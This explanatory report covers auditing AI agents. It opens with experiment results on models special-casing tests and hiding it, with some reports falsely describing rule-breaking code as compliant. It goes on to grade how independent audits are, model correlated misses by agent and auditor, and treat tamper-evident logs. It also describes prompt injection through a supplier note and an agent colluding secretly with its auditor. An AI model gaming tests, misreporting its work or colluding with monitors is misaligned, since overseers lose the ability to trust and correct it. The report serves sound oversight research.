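| Sentence added to the instructions | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
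| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The warnings reduced cheating, although none of them mentioned a penalty. A plain rule worked at least as well without changing the chance of detection, which is hard to explain if the model was weighing gains against expected penalties. The difference between one cheat and six could be chance, but *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found a similar pattern across several models. A stated rule deterred all of its preregistered models, while a threat of review deterred only one. Some models may not have regarded special cases as forbidden until they were told.

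The models Ghosh tested also did little to hide their cheating. In the baseline and AI-reviewer runs, Sonnet 5.5 and two other Claude models cheated 55 times, and whenever Ghosh asked for a final report, it admitted the cheating. Ghosh offered Sonnet a way to run commands that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. None of the four remaining cheats used it, though four is too few to support much of a conclusion. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found more concealment, with 22% of reports describing rule-breaking code as compliant and 33% of solutions disguising a special case as a general rule.

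Agents do respond to costs in other settings. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung in which 20 models each ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. The simulation charged the agents for the text they generated, including their reasoning, and they saved money by dismissing most refund requests instead of weighing them. Soltes compares their behaviour to people's short-sighted and biased decisions. A short-sighted agent might ignore a 1% chance of losing 1,000 but respond to a 10% chance of losing 100, although the average loss is the same. Someone would have to test this on the agent being audited before relying on rare audits with very large penalties.

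### Credit for stopping and for disclosure

An agent has a particular reason to cheat when it cannot complete its task and earns credit only for completion. Suppose completion earns 10 points, cheating takes effort worth 0.5 points, and a caught cheat earns nothing. If the provider catches 20% of cheats, cheating is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.5, or 7.5 points on average, while stopping is worth zero. Even at a detection rate of 90%, cheating is worth 0.5 points, because an agent that is caught loses only a reward it would not have earned by stopping.

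Gans and Holden propose giving credit for recognising that a task cannot be completed safely. In this example, the credit would have to exceed 7.5 points at the lower detection rate but only 0.5 at the higher one, so better audits reduce the credit needed. A large credit can lead an agent to give up on tasks it might have finished. An agent with a 60% chance of finishing a difficult task honestly would earn 6 points on average by trying, so it would do better to give up and collect 7.5. The provider could give the credit only when the task really is impossible, but someone would have to check that it is.

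Giving agents credit for disclosing violations involves a similar trade-off. In the earlier illustration, at an audit rate of 40%, an agent that conceals a violation loses 2.72 on average. If the provider reduces the penalty to 2.5 for agents that disclose, every violator will disclose. Violations rise from 320 to 375 because violators now lose slightly less, but the provider learns of all 375 instead of 46. OpenAI's confession training goes further by letting the model keep its whole reward for the violation, which in the illustration would produce full disclosure but no deterrence.

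Ghosh's pilot study, with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, tried a simpler approach than giving credit for reporting failure. It told the model not to edit the tests and to say so if they could not all pass. The model reported failure in all 12 runs. In another 12 runs, Ghosh left out the instruction to report and, in half of them, told the model that reporting failure would block a release. The model declared the task done in four of these 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem each time. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, and an instruction to report failure is not the same as credit for it in the model's objective.

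## Grading how independent an audit of an agent is

Random audits deter an agent only if the auditor recognises violations and reports them. An auditor who works for the developer may keep quiet, one that runs on the agent's own model may share that model's blind spots, and any auditor can draw wrong conclusions from an altered log. In their September 2026 paper *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, the computer scientists Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander grade audits from 0 to 3 on each of these weaknesses.

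| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and agent share | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model family and version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote the account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, which controls the logs |
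| 2 | A separate firm that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before the entry reaches the log |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because anyone who wants an undeserved clean opinion can attack the weakest point. An audit gets 0 if the auditor uses the agent's own model to read the agent's account, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If a vendor will not disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared technology is at most 1.

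### The procurement agent in three set-ups

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to a hypothetical agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery records, flags mismatches and drafts findings. They consider four faults: a supplier's note contains an instruction that makes the agent drop a mismatch, a duplicate invoice names a different payee, an operator rewrites the log, and the agent secretly coordinates with an auditing agent.

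In the first set-up, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own work. All three grades are 0. If a supplier's note has persuaded the agent to drop a mismatch, the agent will probably leave that mismatch out of its statement too.

In the second, the company's internal audit team has another agent from the same model family redo the matching from the provider's logs. The grades are 1 for control, 0 for shared technology and 1 for evidence, so the audit as a whole still gets 0. This agent works in a separate context, which should remove self-attribution bias, but the supplier's note may fool it too.

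In the third audit, an outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a program that follows fixed rules, using records that the company could not easily have faked. Its grades are 2, 3 and 3. The overall grade is 2 only because of how the firm is paid, and it would rise to 3 if a regulator appointed the same firm to do the same work.

### When agent and auditor miss the same fault

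The case against the second set-up rests on common-cause misses. If the agent misses a share *pA* of faults and the auditor a share *pB*, the chance that both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = pA pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0 the misses are unrelated, and the second term disappears. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. Both then miss 4% at ρ = 0, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1.

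If an agent misses 20 out of 100 faults, an auditor that also has a 20% miss rate would catch 16 of those 20 if its misses were unrelated to the agent's, but only 8 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Testing the auditor alone would give the same miss rate in both cases, so measuring how much it adds requires testing it on faults the agent has missed.

Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. For *n* auditors, the share of the panel that misses a fault has a variance of p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. With independent auditors, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent auditors that the panel is worth:

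n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.5, two auditors are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, ten to 1.82 and a hundred to 1.98. As the number of auditors grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, which is two here, but never exceeds it.

Nobody has measured ρ for audits of agents. The nearest evidence Ghanem and Al-Bander found is a study of nine language models acting as judges, whose votes were worth about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, even though the models came from seven families. The judges were scoring text rather than looking for violations, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that switching to another vendor's model reduces the correlation less than buyers might hope.

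The "worth at most two" limit applies to the panel's average verdict. It doesn't determine how often every member misses the same fault, which depends on why their misses are correlated. A fixed share of faults might get past every reviewer, as when an injected instruction works on a whole model family. Or faults might vary smoothly in difficulty, so that each extra reviewer has some chance of catching even a hard one. The table compares the two cases for reviewers who each miss 20% of faults and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5.

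| Reviewers, including the agent | All miss, if some faults defeat everyone | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 3.4% |

Two independent reviewers would both miss 4%. Ten correlated reviewers do much worse than that in the first case and slightly better in the second. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this objection to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. Testing reviewers in pairs cannot distinguish the two cases, so an auditor would need to test at least three together.

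Some correlation between their errors would remain even if agent and auditor shared no technology. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. An auditing program with fixed rules avoids the blind spots of a language model, but if it receives the same invoice as the agent with the last page missing, it will also miss whatever was on that page.

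### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how many faults each audit would find and report among those the agent missed. They calculated these estimates from values they chose, and no one has tested the set-ups on a real agent.

| Fault | Agent attests to itself | Internal team, same model family | Outside firm, different technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction hides a mismatch | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
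| Duplicate invoice, altered payee | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Operator rewrites the log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Agent and auditor coordinate secretly | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

The 5.9% figure assumes that the agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a common cause with the agent's, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Of 100 faults the agent missed, the auditor would then miss 90 for the same reason and catch about 9.9 of the other 10, and the team would report 60% of those it caught. The result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% if the common-cause share varies from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%.

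The model's zeros are also assumptions. It assigns zero to self-review and to the chance of detecting a rewritten log when the provider controls the logs, but a real internal team could compare the log with the bank statement. The model also leaves out anything human auditors find without the second agent, so 5.9% would be a poor estimate of what an internal audit team achieves.

The outside firm's results depend on how much its mixture of models and fixed rules reduces common-cause misses. If the fixed rules help only with the faults they were designed for, the 77.3% falls to 45.8%. The model also doesn't account for false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would appear to do very well.

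On the same assumptions, an internal team with different technology and attested records would find and report at least 51.6% of each of the four kinds of fault. An outside firm using the agent's own model family would find and report only 8.9% of three of those kinds. The exact numbers mean little, but the comparison is a good reason not to equate "external" with "independent".

It also shows a weakness in using the lowest grade as the overall grade. The internal team is graded 1 overall, yet it does better than an audit graded 2 on every scale, which can find and report as little as 45.8%. A 1 for control and a 1 for shared technology may not be equally serious. The proposal therefore requires auditors to publish all three grades, and a reader who sees only the lowest should ask for the others.

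### Tamper-evident and attested records

The third scale grades the evidence. Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering, from unprotected logs, through append-only logs, to signed chains of fingerprinted entries.

If the company holds the signing key, it could still change an entry from March in a signed chain, recalculate every later fingerprint and sign the new version. An outside witness can detect this if the company regularly sends it the latest fingerprint, which depends on all the earlier entries. If someone later rewrites the March entry, the new fingerprints will not match the one the witness received. Web browsers use public logs in a similar way to detect improperly issued website certificates.

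The witness cannot tell whether an entry was true when the provider logged it. A provider could discard the real record of a payment and log an invented one, and the chain would preserve the invented one. *Attested* records are meant to stop this. The agent runs in a sealed part of a processor. The processor takes a fingerprint of the loaded program and its settings, then signs it. Only that program has the key for signing the agent's records. The auditor checks that the fingerprint matches the published version of the agent and that each record has a signature from the right key, which an invented record would lack.

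Attestation shows which program in a sealed processor produced a record, but not whether that program is well designed. It also fails if an attacker compromises the hardware. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular output could in principle replace the hardware, but Ghanem and Al-Bander think they are not ready for the largest models.

Whether attestation is worthwhile depends on whom the auditor distrusts. Detecting the four faults in the procurement example doesn't require it, so raising the evidence grade from 2 to 3 doesn't change any of the results. If fabricated records are added as a fifth possible fault, no audit with an evidence grade below 3 can detect them.

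### Intact but incomplete

A record can be genuine and still leave out what the auditor needs. Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn applied the grades to his company's own records of 3,413 public web addresses. For 82 addresses, the system might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the system's limit, so a valid signature on the record covers only the beginning of the page.

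Ghanem and Al-Bander responded by requiring each important record to include a statement of its scope, which gives the population the record came from, whether the observation finished, and what was excluded and why. A perfectly preserved log of payments above $5,000 would then at least be labeled as containing no smaller ones, so an auditor looking for split invoices would know to look elsewhere.

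Some actions leave no record. In Gupta's design, the service that signs receipts sits between the agent and its tools and rejects any call that bypasses it. The log therefore contains every call made through the service, but not the actions of, for example, a program the agent wrote earlier that runs elsewhere. Each receipt contains only fingerprints of the inputs and results, so an auditor can use it to confirm that an invoice is the one the agent processed, but cannot read the amount from the receipt.

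Nian and colleagues set out five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The examples here are for the paying agent.

| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | How the log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | It shows a payment but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | What led up to the action | It omits a blocked $9,000 payment that the agent then split in two |
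| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | It has no field for the manager's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused the action | It names the subagent that paid, but not the agent that told it to |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone altered the record | The operator can edit it |

The evidence grade, from 0 to 3, covers only the last condition, so an attested log with no approval field would still get the top grade. Nian and colleagues compared existing tools and frameworks and found that none met all five conditions. Lifecycle coverage and integrity were the most neglected.

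Auditors can sometimes reconstruct missing information. One method hides a faint statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed all the agents' identifiers, the method attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, far too little to decide who was responsible. The method also cannot show whether an action broke a rule or whether someone altered the record.

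### Choosing tests for what the logs leave out

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* offers a method for choosing tests, or *probes*, to fill the blind spots in an agent's logs. It compares how often the agent will meet each situation in its intended use with how often the existing logs contain it. The logs may come from an older version of the agent or from people doing the same job. The auditor then chooses the probes that minimise

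Ψ = Σ d²/q

Here *d* is the share of the agent's future work that consists of a particular action in a particular situation, and *q* is the corresponding share of the combined logs and probes. The sum covers every pair of action and situation. Ψ is 1 if *d* and *q* are equal for every pair, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches zero for something the agent will do.

Suppose, looking only at situations, that 10% of the invoices a new payment agent receives will be in a foreign currency. The auditor has logs of 900 invoices from the old agent, nine of them (1%) foreign. Ψ is then 0.9²/0.99 + 0.1²/0.01, or about 1.82. If the auditor can run 100 probes, 91 should use foreign invoices and nine should use domestic ones. The logs and probes together then contain 100 foreign invoices out of 1,000, and Ψ falls to 1.

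The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the average squared error of the auditor's estimate has an upper limit proportional to Ψ divided by the amount of data. In this example, the probes roughly halve that limit, while another 100 invoices from the old logs would lower it by only a tenth.

The calculation is harder when the auditor cannot simply put the agent into a situation. A test car, for example, has to drive to a difficult junction before the auditor can see how it behaves there. Under this method, the auditor therefore considers only situations that a probe can reach, and revises the plan after each round of tests. In two simulated environments and a study using driving records from Waymo, the method gave more accurate estimates than using the logs alone or choosing probes in other ways.

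The method has two drawbacks for an auditor of rules. It estimates the agent's average performance and concentrates on common situations, so it would use few probes on a forged invoice that arrives once in 10,000, however much damage that invoice could do. The auditor would have to give such cases extra weight. The method also requires the auditor to know how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation, which an outsider seldom knows about a commercial language model.

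### Where company internal audit departments fit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that leading AI companies should set up internal audit departments like those at banks and most listed companies. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the company's risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how much to trust that report. Schuett found no public sign that any leading AI developer had such a department when he revised the article in 2024.

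Internal audit departments fall between grades 1 and 2 on the scale for control. Grade 1 is for a team with the same reporting line as the people it audits, and grade 2 is for a separate organisation. An internal audit department belongs to the company but reports to the board. Grade 1 is probably the safer choice, because Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their internal auditors.

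The choice of staff also affects the grade. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares three arrangements. Employees can examine secret material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially, and auditors who come from the technical teams may have to check controls they designed. An outside provider looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to sensitive information and may have a conflict of interest if it sells the company other services. That conflict is the objection to Accenture's role at Anthropic. The paper favours the third arrangement, a permanent head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists.

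The British bank Monzo outsourced internal audit completely in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and by 2024 did most of it with its own staff. That change lowers its grade for control from 2 to about 1, although the auditors may well have come to understand the bank better.

Timing is a problem under any of these arrangements. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but the paper estimates that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three new models could appear between audits. An annual audit may be enough for questions such as who can approve a release, but not for a checker's miss rate. The paper also describes rapid reviews that give more limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

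A department that used the developer's model to read the developer's logs would get the same grades as the second procurement set-up. It could report to a highly independent board and still miss what the agent missed. The cheapest way to improve its audit may be to repeat some of the checks with another vendor's model, or to give the task to people.

### What laws and standards ask of auditors

Most of the detailed rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed them until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

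Under the Act, the developer assesses its own system for most of the listed uses. Some biometric systems and regulated products need an assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to do this. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3 for control. That score seems generous, because the developer normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees, which matches their description of a 2.

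Annex VII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, in effect lets the notified body rely on the developer's testing. The notified body examines the developer's documentation and may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. The annex gives no criteria for when the developer's testing is good enough, whereas accounting standards set conditions for using internal auditors' work. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

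The Act has no rules on internal audit departments, as Schuett points out. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many leading developers have signed, does require signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage the most serious risks adequately. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company decides whether its own staff or an outside firm does the assessment.

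ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, the procedures they use to oversee their AI. It requires certifiers to be impartial, but according to Ghanem and Al-Bander it does not address shared technology or whether someone could have altered the evidence. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which has required independent bias audits since 2023, also defines independence only by who the auditor is.

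British government guidance from September 2026 advises public bodies to have people outside the project team test their AI and to keep logs for later review. A department could follow both recommendations even if the testers used models from the agent's own family and the operator could edit the logs. That audit would get 0 on the scale from 0 to 3.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, found in 2025 that the six largest UK accounting firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected the quality of their audits. A firm that used such a tool to test an agent's checker would need to know the tool's miss rate as well as the checker's.
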